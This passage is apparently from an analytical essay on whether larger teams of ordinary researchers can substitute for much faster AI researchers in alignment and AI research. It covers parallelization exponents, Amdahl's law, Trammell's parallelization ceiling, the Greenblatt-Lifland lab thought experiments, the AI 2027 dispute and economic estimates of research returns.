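Matching a fifty-fold speedup takes 50 times the people if λ is 1, about 180 times at 0.75, about 18,000 times at 0.4 and about 460,000 times at 0.3. Estimates of λ come mostly from statistics on growing fields and are imprecise enough that all of these values are worth considering.

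Matching 20 fast researchers takes about 3,700 ordinary ones if λ is 0.75, about 350,000 if it is 0.4, and more than nine million if it is 0.3. The 20 make progress 2.7 times as fast as 1,000 ordinary researchers if λ is 0.75, and about 10 times as fast if it is 0.4.

When the exponent is low, even small gains in output require much more input. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calculates that doubling output takes four times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1.

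If AI systems do the research, the exponent λ also affects how a developer should use its computers. Suppose the same hardware could run either 1,000 copies at ordinary speed or 20 copies at fifty times that speed. The 20 fast copies make more progress whenever λ is below 1, and their advantage grows as λ falls. Hardware limits this gain, because running each copy faster usually becomes less efficient at some point.

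Many models of AI progress are no help in comparing people with speed, because they add the two together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems that expand the "effective R&D workforce" as they get better and faster. In the benchmark model of growth economics, as Tadepalli points out, research depends on a single stock of efficiency units, with no distinction between types of researchers. A researcher who is fifty times as fast then counts as fifty researchers, and λ applies to both in the same way. Fifty people replace a fifty-fold speedup by assumption, whatever λ is. (The same assumption lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible.)

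A forecast of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by improving AI research, doesn't determine λ either. In Tadepalli's model, one of the two conditions for such an explosion is that λη/β exceeds 1, where η describes how quickly better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run. He estimates this ratio at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. But the data identify λ only in combination with the other quantities. If η is 1, for example, the ratio is 1 whether λ and β are both 0.8 or both 0.4. The explosion forecast is the same in both cases, but matching a fifty-fold speedup takes about 130 people if λ is 0.8 and 18,000 if it is 0.4.

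Tadepalli replaces the single stock with many research tasks that complement one another. AI systems can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed what the people alone would produce multiplied by

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law: with a tenth of the tasks left to people, output rises at most 10-fold. At the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. So a tenth of the work that extra labour can't touch is a much weaker limit if researchers can get round a shortage there by doing more elsewhere, for instance by running many cheap experiments where they would otherwise have had to think hard about which one to run.

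### Trammell's ceiling

If λ is constant, adding people can speed up progress without limit. In the earlier robot factory example, engineers can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. But if 100 engineers could do it in a year and λ is 0.75, the power law implies that about 200 million could do it in ten minutes, which is barely enough time for them to start work.

Trammell keeps most of the standard growth model but changes what goes into it. The effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the raw input of researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" that lets people divide the work, carry it out, coordinate it and combine the results. In symbols,

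effective input = the smaller of N and P,

where P is the number of researchers that today's tools and organisation can absorb. His example of such technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one research project can make use of more computing power at once.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, can use at most 10,000, and has a λ of 0.75. Hiring up to that ceiling makes progress 5.6 times as fast, and further hiring does nothing. To match a fifty-fold speedup, the field would need about 184,000 researchers, so the ceiling would have to rise 18-fold. If better tools doubled the ceiling every year, that would take just over four years. More researchers could eventually substitute for faster research, but someone with a three-year deadline couldn't count on that happening in time.

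Better tools can raise the limit on how much adding researchers speeds up the work, but developing those tools also takes research, which has a similar limit.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only advances such as faster chips make a single run shorter. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and decide who should pursue what. AI researchers may find this much easier than people do, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once.

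What happens after that depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases.

- If it improves at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard growth model gives the right answer.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, automated research still accelerates without limit, only more slowly.
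- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep on rising.

These cases are hard to distinguish using historical statistics. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of the world's research effort at less than 5 per cent a year, which gives institutions time to adapt. It also estimates that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. Fitting a power law to the slow period may give a good estimate of λ without showing anything about where the ceiling is, because the data contain no case in which a field reached it.

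Trammell doesn't estimate the ceiling either. He says hardly anyone has studied the question, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. The researchers would then test how much better coordination tools changed that size. They would have to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem as the easy improvements run out.

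The paper in which he sets out the model also suggests looking at the history of improvements to NanoGPT. People could have found them all at once if most of them work just as well without the others, but probably only one after another if they work only in combination.

Both tests would be more informative about capabilities research and empirical alignment research than about conceptual alignment research. An agent can check an improvement to NanoGPT by timing a training run, which makes it easy to combine the work of many agents. Researchers can't check a theory of an AI system's goals this way, so a ceiling measured on NanoGPT is likely to be too high for conceptual research.

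### When discovery is a lottery

Even with a huge number of chips, researchers couldn't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each of an AI model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, storing every possible version of the model with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, but if they can recognise promising options, having many researchers can be just as good as having fast ones.

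In the simplest model, each person has a certain chance of making a discovery, so more people make more discoveries. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes Heinz von Foerster's use of this idea to model economic history, in which those discoveries also support a larger population. The model fits the broad pattern of history, in which the world's population barely grew between 2000 BC and 1000 BC but doubled between 1910 and 1960. This is weak evidence about alignment, because it concerns everything humanity discovered over thousands of years, while alignment researchers may need a few particular discoveries by a certain date.

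Suppose each researcher has a one in a thousand chance per year of finding the idea a field needs, and that their attempts are independent. One researcher waits 1,000 years on average, 20 wait about 50 years, and 1,000 wait about a year. Twenty researchers working at fifty times the speed also wait about a year. In general, N researchers cut the expected wait N-fold, just as a speedup of N would. This is the power law with λ equal to 1, and it is the best case for adding researchers.

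The lottery resembles some real searches more than others. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* argues that a project with several promising approaches to each obstacle can use large resources more efficiently than one that depends on a single speculative advance, because separate teams can pursue the approaches in parallel and the failure of one doesn't stop the rest. A field with a hundred plausible approaches to alignment would gain a lot from a hundred teams, but if every approach needs the same missing concept, most of the teams will get stuck at the same point.

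Researchers who choose ideas independently also duplicate work and miss ideas. If 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 ideas at random, they leave about 370 ideas untouched while others get two or three researchers each. To have a 99 per cent chance that somebody tries a given idea, the field needs about 4,600 researchers. Gabrovski (2023), in *Coordination frictions and economic growth*, studies an economy in which firms choose research projects in this uncoordinated way. He finds that some innovations never happen and the economy does less research overall, both of which reduce growth. A shared list of who is trying what would solve the problem in the example, though researchers may not want to take the idea that everyone else has passed over.

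A more serious limit appears when each attempt takes a minimum time. Suppose that nobody can tell whether an idea works without spending five years on it at ordinary speed, and that this comes on top of the wait for somebody to think of the right one. The expected time for N researchers at speed s is then

5/s + 1,000/(sN) years.

The group of 1,000 now needs about 6 years. The 20 fast researchers need about 1.1 years, because they complete the five-year test in five weeks. A million ordinary researchers would still need slightly more than 5 years. The test is now the lottery's critical path. Adding researchers doesn't shorten it, so once N is large it takes up almost all of the remaining time.

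Many researchers are most likely to substitute for faster serial research when ideas are hard to find but quick to test. This may often be true of empirical alignment research with good benchmarks. Soares's research leaders are in the opposite position, because each of their approaches takes 30 years.

### A price or a prohibition

The models differ most over large speedups. This is how many times the people each of them requires to match a given speedup:

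| Model | Two-fold speedup | Five-fold speedup | Fifty-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with no minimum time | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Power law, λ = 0.75 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 180 |
| Power law, λ = 0.4 | 5.7 | 56 | 18,000 |
| Power law, λ = 0.3 | 10 | 210 | 460,000 |
| Amdahl's law, a tenth of the work serial | 2.3 | 9 | Impossible |
| Critical path with Soares's numbers, starting from one researcher | 2 | 5 | Impossible |
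| Critical path with Soares's numbers, starting from 40 researchers | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Under the power law, enough people can match any speedup, though their number must grow faster than the speedup does. Under the critical-path model and Trammell's ceiling, people substitute well for speed up to a point, beyond which no number of them is enough. It is therefore easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a small team. If a tenth of the work is serial and one researcher gets a little help, output rises almost in proportion, as if λ were 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.5 for a team of 9 and 0.1 for a team of 81. An analyst who measured λ on the smallest team and assumed it was constant would expect 77 people to match a fifty-fold speedup, when no number of people can.

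A forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warns against applying the standard growth model far outside the conditions in which anyone has observed it, partly because research parallelizes only to a limited extent. The warning also applies to pessimists, because a low λ measured in a badly organised field might reflect duplication that better tools would remove. In that case, it would take fewer people to replace speed than the estimate implies.

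Substitution can also be possible under a formula but require far too many researchers to be practical. Naam points out that returns to more input may be logarithmic, so that each doubling of input adds the same amount of output. If two researchers make progress twice as fast as one, then four are three times as fast as one, and eight are four times as fast. Matching a fifty-fold speedup would take 49 doublings from one researcher, or about 560 trillion researchers.

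Whether there is a ceiling on the number of researchers who can usefully contribute hardly matters for humans. At a λ of 0.3, matching 20 fast researchers would take at least nine million people, and nobody can hire that many to study alignment. The ceiling could matter a great deal for AI researchers. A developer might one day be able to run nine million copies of a capable system, which would match the 20 fast researchers if the power law still held for a group that large. If the ceiling were 10,000, the nine million copies would achieve no more than 10,000 would.

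## Thought experiments comparing large research labs with fast ones

The formulas that turn headcount into speed need numbers that nobody has measured for alignment research. Another approach is to describe laboratories that differ in speed and size and ask which would get more done. The AI researchers who work fifty times faster than humans come from a thought experiment of this kind, which Greenblatt and Lifland published in 2025 to estimate how much AI progress would speed up once AI systems did all of an AI company's research. Their example is about capabilities research, but much of the reasoning also applies to empirical alignment research, which uses the same machines and many of the same skills.

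### Three companies with equal computing power

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. SlowCorp has a week to do its work and a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, none better than the median researcher at such a company. AutomatedCorp employs AI systems that match the best human researchers and do fifty years of work in one calendar year. All three have the same total computing power, measured in years of use of the H100, a chip made for AI.

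| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | What a leading company could hire while growing fast | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
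| Total researcher-years | About 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |

SlowCorp would presumably achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in at most about a tenth of the year, or five weeks. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with fifty times as much serial time and more and better researchers. If the speed and skill of present-day humans are not special, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help about as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. That suggests a speedup of at least ten-fold, and their best guess is 20-fold.

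The argument also works in reverse. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect automation to achieve little.

To show why the human level shouldn't be special, they imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do, have no AI researchers better than our median, and have about as much computing power as we do. For these aliens, the move from their NormalCorp to their AutomatedCorp would be much like our move from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. People who don't know whether they are the slow aliens in someone else's thought experiment should give roughly the same answer in both cases.

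This is a reasonable way to guess when nothing better is available, but the 20-fold figure is still a guess based on another guess.

### Separating speed from numbers

AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp in speed, numbers and quality at once, so the 20-fold figure doesn't show whether a large human laboratory could replace a fast one. Greenblatt and Lifland do state their assumptions about numbers, giving SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp fifty times NormalCorp's. They chose these ratios so that each increase in headcount would give about the same speedup. This implies a parallelization exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and about 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, which makes each speedup a little over three-fold.

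One commenter thought even this might be too generous, because large projects are hard to manage and a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights fifty times each. The work of combining results and assigning tasks might also grow faster than the number of groups. The commenter therefore expected a speedup closer to 10-fold than 20-fold. Greenblatt agreed that such penalties might be severe, but replied that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. With an exponent of 0.4, fifty times as many people are equivalent to about a 5-fold increase in speed, far less than the 50-fold increase that each researcher already has. He said 0.4 was around the harshest penalty he had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

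The reply defends AutomatedCorp well, but it weakens the case that more researchers can replace faster ones. At an exponent of 0.3, the extra people multiply the effect of AutomatedCorp's labour by about 3.2 and the extra speed multiplies it by 50, for a total of about 160-fold before allowing for quality. The guess is only 20-fold because computing power stays the same. If this limit weakens the effects of speed and numbers in the same proportion, speed alone would make NormalCorp about ten times as fast, and extra people alone would make it about twice as fast. Both figures would be lower if better quality accounts for part of the 20-fold gain.

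A fourth company would directly test whether more researchers can make up for less time. Suppose it has one week, like SlowCorp, but 200,000 researchers as good as NormalCorp's. It puts in nearly as many researcher-years as NormalCorp, with the same total computing power. At an exponent of 0.4, its researchers together work about five times as fast as NormalCorp's 4,000 but have only a fiftieth of the time, so they make about a tenth of the progress. At 0.7, they make just under a third. Most people would probably also guess that the company makes much less progress than NormalCorp, if only because it is hard to say what 200,000 researchers would do at the start.

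Commenters disagreed about the exponent partly because they pictured research differently. One suggested that some people imagine a deep and narrow tree of discoveries, in which speeding up most of the workers makes little difference, while others imagine a wide tree in which every slow branch can be bypassed. This commenter proposed building simple models of such trees. Greenblatt doubted that the models would add much to the evidence from how parallel AI research already is and from what economists usually find.

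He and Lifland also assume that somebody has already solved the problem of AI researchers thinking too much alike.

### Where the symmetry might fail

Part of SlowCorp's difficulty is that a week is very short for people, who need time to get started and to switch tasks. They may get more than fifty times as much done in a year as in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computing power. They say fifty years in a row may be worth more than fifty separate years for similar reasons, though they concede that the problem is probably worse for a single week.

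The change in researcher quality is also uneven. SlowCorp loses its best people and keeps its median, while AutomatedCorp keeps the best and raises everyone else to their level. If a few outstanding researchers make most of the difference, losing them would hurt more than having thousands more of them would help. Giving AutomatedCorp some researchers far better than any human would have made the steps symmetrical, but this was thought harder for readers to imagine.

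Another possible asymmetry is that, if NormalCorp has already found the best balance between staff and chips, SlowCorp would lose more from having less labour than AutomatedCorp would gain from having more. Similarly, a farm would grow much less wheat with a hundred times less water, but might grow hardly any more with a hundred times more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much. Computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and has remained useful throughout. Companies also can't hire people who work much faster at any price, so they have never been able to balance employees' speed against chips.

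A commenter replied that research practices had years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and its week is too short for an ordinary training run of a leading model. If companies had always worked under these conditions, training runs would be far more parallel and might finish in a day, and much more of the experimentation would be automated. SlowCorp is therefore slow partly because it has too little labour and partly because nobody designed its methods for its unusual mix of resources. Only the lack of labour has a counterpart in AutomatedCorp's gains. The same caution applies to the fourth company, since a field that grew to 200,000 people over decades would organise itself better than one that hired them all at once.

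Another reader found it hard to separate slow thinking from slow machines. A training run generally doesn't go ten times faster on ten times as many chips, because moving data between them takes time. Readers are meant to ignore this limit in the thought experiment, for instance by imagining that SlowCorp has ten million chips that are each fifty times as fast. The reader accepted that rule, but the limit still affected their intuition. The comparison may therefore be persuasive partly because of a hardware limit that it is supposed to exclude.

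Jonathan Mann, a reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepted much of the symmetry argument but still expected strongly diminishing returns. He thought that discovery often depends on conceptual bottlenecks that people can't easily work on in parallel, and that a fundamental insight leads to rapid progress and then a period of smaller improvements. This is a stronger objection to AutomatedCorp's headcount than to its speed, because a researcher who thinks fifty times as fast could reach the next fundamental insight sooner, unless finding it also takes experiments or a different kind of mind.

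### A month of lead in 2023

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an earlier calculation about alignment itself. In his scenario, a cautious group of AI developers is some months ahead of its competitors. When further progress becomes too dangerous, the group stops improving its AI systems and uses its lead to have them do alignment research. He calculated that each month of lead would be worth as much as 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

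The calculation starts with a language model that the group has trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. Running on the same chips, copies of the model could together produce about 20 million tokens (word fragments) per second. Each copy produces about 50 tokens per second, one after another. Finnveden assumed that 100 tokens contribute as much to alignment as one second of a human researcher's work, and that the model produces them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each.

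Ten tokens in a row take a fifth of a second, so an AI researcher works five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, which makes 15 months of research per month. The copies together do a little over 200,000 seconds of human research every second, and dividing this by 15 gives roughly 15,000 researchers. (The division should probably be by 5, because working longer hours doesn't make a copy use more chips at any one moment. On Finnveden's own assumptions the group could then run at least 40,000 copies.)

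The result combines a 15-fold serial speedup with a very large number of workers. If people and speed were interchangeable, 225,000 humans at ordinary speed could replace the 15,000 fast researchers. If the parallelization exponent is 0.4, replacing them would take about 13 million.

The share of the benefit that comes from speed depends on the assumption of ten parallel streams. If the 100 tokens had to come one after another, each AI researcher would do only one and a half months of research per month, though there would be ten times as many researchers. Finnveden said he had more or less made up the 100-token figure and wanted someone to produce a better analysis. He also considered a model trained with a thousand times the computing power over four months. In his calculation, the extra chips would increase the number of researchers to 1.5 million but not their speed, so they would still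 work for 15 months.

The chip and token figures are now outdated, but the structure of the estimate is still useful because it shows that the same forecast of "researcher-years" from AI can correspond to very different combinations of speed and number of researchers.

### How fast AI researchers might think

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, breaks the fifty-fold speed down further. AI researchers gain a factor of three from working at all hours, five from thinking faster, two from better coordination, and two from varying how much computing they use and passing work to cheaper, faster models. The product is 60, which the essay rounds down to 50. Human laboratories could copy some of this by having three shifts work on one problem around the clock, if each shift could take over the last one's train of thought.

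The essay's guess is that a company could run about 20,000 such researchers when AI first fully automates its research. They would do as much work as a million people who could merge, fifty at a time, into single researchers who think fifty times as fast. As in the comparison between the 1,000 researchers and the 20, the ability to merge matters more when the exponent is lower.

A forum post imagined much greater speeds and predicted that making language models faster would matter far more than running more copies. It compared models producing 100,000 tokens per second with human speech at about three. The models would be about 30,000 times as fast as a person and would have some 80 years to think in a single day. Greenblatt pointed out that the estimate relied on a figure of ten microseconds, which is the time for one layer of a model. A token has to pass through all the layers, which takes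 between one and ten milliseconds. The writer then revised the speed of 2025 models to nearer 100 times human speed.

Even the factor of 100 only compares how fast models and people produce words. People may think faster than they speak, and a model may need many tokens to do what a person does in a moment. This helps explain why the Redwood essay allows only a factor of five for faster thinking.

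The post's argument for speed is that new ideas build on the results of old ones, which doesn't depend on the larger figure. The writer also noted that hardly anyone concentrates on one problem for decades, and that there is no good evidence that a country with ten times the population produces ten times the intellectual output. But national output also depends on wealth, education and culture, so comparing countries gives only weak evidence about the value of extra researchers.

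Another forum user made the stronger claim that AI researchers' crucial advantage is serial speed, not throughput (the total amount of work they do). This user argued that extra throughput has diminishing returns, while speed accelerates theory and software proportionally, provided there is enough throughput to keep the work going. An opponent replied that chess programs gain only a little playing strength each time their thinking time doubles, and that researchers who think quickly but get experimental data at a fixed rate will spend most of the extra time on simulations. The advocate of speed answered that human research also has diminishing returns. The theories of 2110 might be only slightly better than those of 2100, but either would be an enormous advance in 2031.

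The chess example shows that thinking longer about one position has limited value. Research is more like a series of games in which the player learns from each result, so the example probably understates the value of speed. The opponent's remark about data is a more serious objection.

### Waiting for experiments

Pure mathematics needs hardly any computing power. Greenblatt imagines a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, and expects that mathematics would advance more than a thousand times as fast. AI researchers copied and sped up in the same way would have to share a limited number of chips. AutomatedCorp has one chip per researcher, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500. If AutomatedCorp can run only a fixed number of large experiments, more ideas help only until its researchers are choosing those experiments as well as anyone could.

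*Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes a reply that better researchers would waste less computing power. The typical employee of an AI company may be ten times worse at using it than the best one. By simple extrapolation, an AI system that surpassed the best employee by two such gaps would be a hundred times better than that employee. This favours better researchers, and perhaps faster ones who can think longer before each experiment. Many median researchers would help only if one of them could recognise the best proposal.

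Critics answered that total computing power may be the wrong measure. In a discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's companies, one commenter argued that the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models limits progress. That number hasn't grown ten-million-fold, because the largest models have grown too. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, because such models are too weak to learn them. Another commenter quoted the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who said in an interview that changes that help a small model can harm a large one.

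Greenblatt replied that a strong version of this view would make almost all past progress irrelevant to future systems, although researchers still use the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. The smaller model might use about a thousand times less training computation, a loss he equated to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress.

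Aiming for a smaller model helps a company that only wants the best system it can build, but alignment researchers who do so may learn how to align a model that nobody intends to use. If some failures appear only in the largest models, large and fast labs both have to wait until such a model exists to study them, and then wait for each training run to end.

### Can labour replace computing power?

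The quantity σ in Tadepalli's model, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, can also describe how well labour replaces computing power. If σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is 0, adding labour without more computing power achieves nothing.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their spending as wages and computing prices changed, using data from various years between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline model the elasticity is about 2.6, so labour and computing power replace each other easily. In an alternative model, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate is close to 0.

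The two results contradict each other because they depend on different interpretations of the growing share of spending that companies devote to computing. If the relevant price is the price per calculation, which has fallen, the growing share suggests that companies are replacing labour with computing. But if companies need frontier experiments, which have become more expensive, it suggests that they can't do without those experiments.

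The data can't settle the question because much of it is guesswork. For instance, the researchers assumed that all four companies spent the same proportion of their computing power on research in every year. They also treated all labour as alike, so even an elasticity of 0 for headcount wouldn't rule out that faster or better researchers could save on experiments. Spending records can't show whether much faster researchers would do so, because companies have had no way to hire them.

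*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes an intermediate assumption, giving cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7 in research effort because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of US spending on research and development. Fifty times the labour with the same equipment then gives about 15 times the research effort, before any penalty for working in parallel. The paper also allows for fixed delays of a few years before more research effort leads to new technology. It expects these delays to postpone a burst of progress but not prevent it. Because alignment research has a deadline, the delay may be as bad for it as having no burst at all.

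Other models treat the limits on research speed separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four reasons why better AI may speed up research less than expected: shortages of human labour, and of computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model and says it therefore can't show when the need for them would prevent an intelligence explosion.

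A severe shortage of experiments would reduce the advantage of fast laboratories over large ones. If 1,000 ordinary researchers and 20 fast ones can each run only ten large experiments a year as a group, both groups may spend most of the year waiting, and the large group has more people to debate which ten to run. The fast group keeps a clear advantage in work that needs few experiments, such as much of conceptual alignment research.

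### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and speed it up 5-fold, then 25-fold, 250-fold and 2,000-fold. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that the slowest parts of the work would limit such speedups. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 per cent of the workload. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and hardly any help with the other ten, those ten still take at least 1 per cent of the original time, so progress can't be more than 100 times as fast.

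Greenblatt replied that the scenario already takes this into account. Its "superhuman AI researcher" must be able to do everything the best human researchers do, including any activity that would otherwise hold back the rest. Such systems might also be 30 times as fast as people and 30 times as numerous. Even if they were no better than humans at the ten difficult activities, and extra copies didn't help, they would still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100-fold to 3,000-fold.

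The critic accepted much of this, and *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But if the milestones are as demanding as Greenblatt says, the critic expects AI to take longer to reach them. He is still unsure how quickly AI is improving at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such speedups are possible with nearly fixed supplies of chips, data and human experts. Greenblatt tried an early version of the slow-company example on him, with 300 mediocre researchers who think a hundred times more slowly. The critic replied that improving AI models might involve activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data, and wanted somebody to list them all.

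Greenblatt's answer to the objection based on Amdahl's law depends on speed, so it doesn't work for a human laboratory that hires 30 times as many people. The critic's objection therefore still applies to adding researchers, though he withdrew it for fast and fully capable AI systems.

### Human reviewers

Even as AI systems do more of the research, people may still have to check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the company's progress towards AI that develops its own successors. According to *Anthropic recursive self improvement*, an online summary of that report, human review becomes the bottleneck when the company's AI model writes code faster than people can review it, which has already happened at Anthropic. Finnveden saw a similar danger that supervisors might be too slow or too few to keep up with automated alignment research.

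Those two shortages have different remedies. If AI systems write a hundred papers on unrelated questions, a hundred people can review them at the same time, and hiring more reviewers speeds up the work. Suppose instead that the research is a chain of fifty steps that would take humans fifty years, and that an AI system completes each step in a week. Without reviews, the AI system would finish in about a year. If a person must spend two weeks checking each step before the next can begin, the research takes nearly three years, and the speedup falls from about 50-fold to about 17-fold. Adding reviewers shortens this only if they can divide a single review between them.

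Researchers could let the AI system keep working and check its work later, but it might then build forty steps on a mistake it made in the tenth.

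## Statistics on what additional researchers contribute

Greenblatt and Lifland had to guess how much a laboratory gains from extra staff. Economists have tried to measure this gain by comparing how fast the number of researchers grew with how fast technology improved. Other researchers have used citations to study what large teams and large fields produce.

### Duplicated effort

In some early models of economic growth, a country that doubles its research workforce and keeps it at the new level will improve its technology twice as fast forever. Economists call this prediction a scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that it doesn't fit the record of industrialized economies. The United States has grown at about 2 per cent a year for two centuries, while its research spending has risen greatly.

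Jones proposed a modified model, and economists have since used models of this kind for particular technologies, such as computer hardware, farming and medicine, as well as for whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for fitting such a model to data, gives the equation

growth rate of technology = θ × I^λ × A^(−β).

This is the power law from the earlier models, divided by A, the level of technology, to give a growth rate. Here I is research effort, θ is a constant, and β again reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

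A patent race is a typical example of the duplicated effort that keeps λ below 1. Several firms run similar research programmes at the same time, each hoping to finish first. When another firm joins, the average researcher contributes less to progress, even though each researcher is as capable as before.

In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on how fast the research workforce grows, and so on population growth. A country that doubles its researchers once gets faster progress until new ideas become so hard to find that growth returns to its earlier rate. The initial size of the boost depends on λ. A temporary boost may still be enough for alignment research, which needs sufficient progress before a deadline rather than a permanently higher growth rate.

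### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress across industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In every case they studied, research effort rose sharply while progress per researcher fell. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites their estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide has grown about 20-fold since 1930, while technology has improved at a roughly constant rate.

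Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a typical graduate's income, so a researcher paid twice that income counts as two.

The 18-fold figure combines any duplication of effort with any increase in the difficulty of the problem. Today's researchers start from a much denser chip, and doubling its density again may be much harder than it was in 1971. The figure is therefore consistent with very different values of λ, and it doesn't show that the work of 17 of every 18 chip researchers is wasted.

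| λ | How many times harder it became to keep up the pace | People needed to match a fifty-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 8.7 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 18,000 |

If λ is 1, 18 times as many researchers would have made progress 18 times as fast on a problem of constant difficulty, so the difficulty must have risen 18-fold to keep the pace unchanged. If λ is 0.4, they would have made progress only 3.2 times as fast, so the difficulty must have risen 3.2-fold. Every row is consistent with the same pace of Moore's law, but the number of people who could replace a fast researcher differs across the rows by a factor of several hundred.

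### Why growth data give only a ratio

When technology improves at a steady rate, the push from a growing workforce must exactly cancel the drag from harder ideas. The equation then reduces to

λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort.

Economists call this ratio the returns to research and usually write it as r. For Moore's law, density doubled about 20 times in four decades while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so r is roughly 5. For the whole economy, r is much lower, at about 0.3. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if λ is 1 and at 2.4 if λ is three quarters. Both pairs give about the same r, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

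To estimate λ and β separately, economists need the number of researchers and the level of technology to vary independently. If a girl gets older and taller every year as she improves at basketball, her record alone doesn't show whether age or height is responsible. If she suddenly grew ten centimetres in a month, any change in her play would give some evidence about the effect of height. Similarly, a sudden change in the number of researchers, before technology has had time to change much, would help economists separate the two parameters.

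*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites two studies as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research. One is about German Jewish émigrés and American invention, and the other, by Borjas and Doran, is about American mathematicians. The second is weaker support for this than the citation implies. Many Soviet mathematicians came to the United States after 1992, and Borjas and Doran found that Americans working on the same topics became less productive. They found no evidence that the total amount of mathematics had grown much.

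Mathematics is probably a better guide to conceptual alignment research than chip-making is. But universities had a limited number of posts, so the newcomers may have taken jobs from Americans without making anyone's research harder. A funder who pays for new alignment posts wouldn't cause that problem. The episode therefore shows that a surge of able theorists can add little, but it doesn't provide a value of λ for a field whose budget grows with its workforce.

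### The values in use

Bloom and colleagues mostly set λ to 1. Slides presenting their work give three reasons: the choice affects only the size of the trend they find, their measure of spending already allows for differences in talent, and there is "No consensus on the right value of λ". An appendix repeats the calculation with λ set to three quarters.

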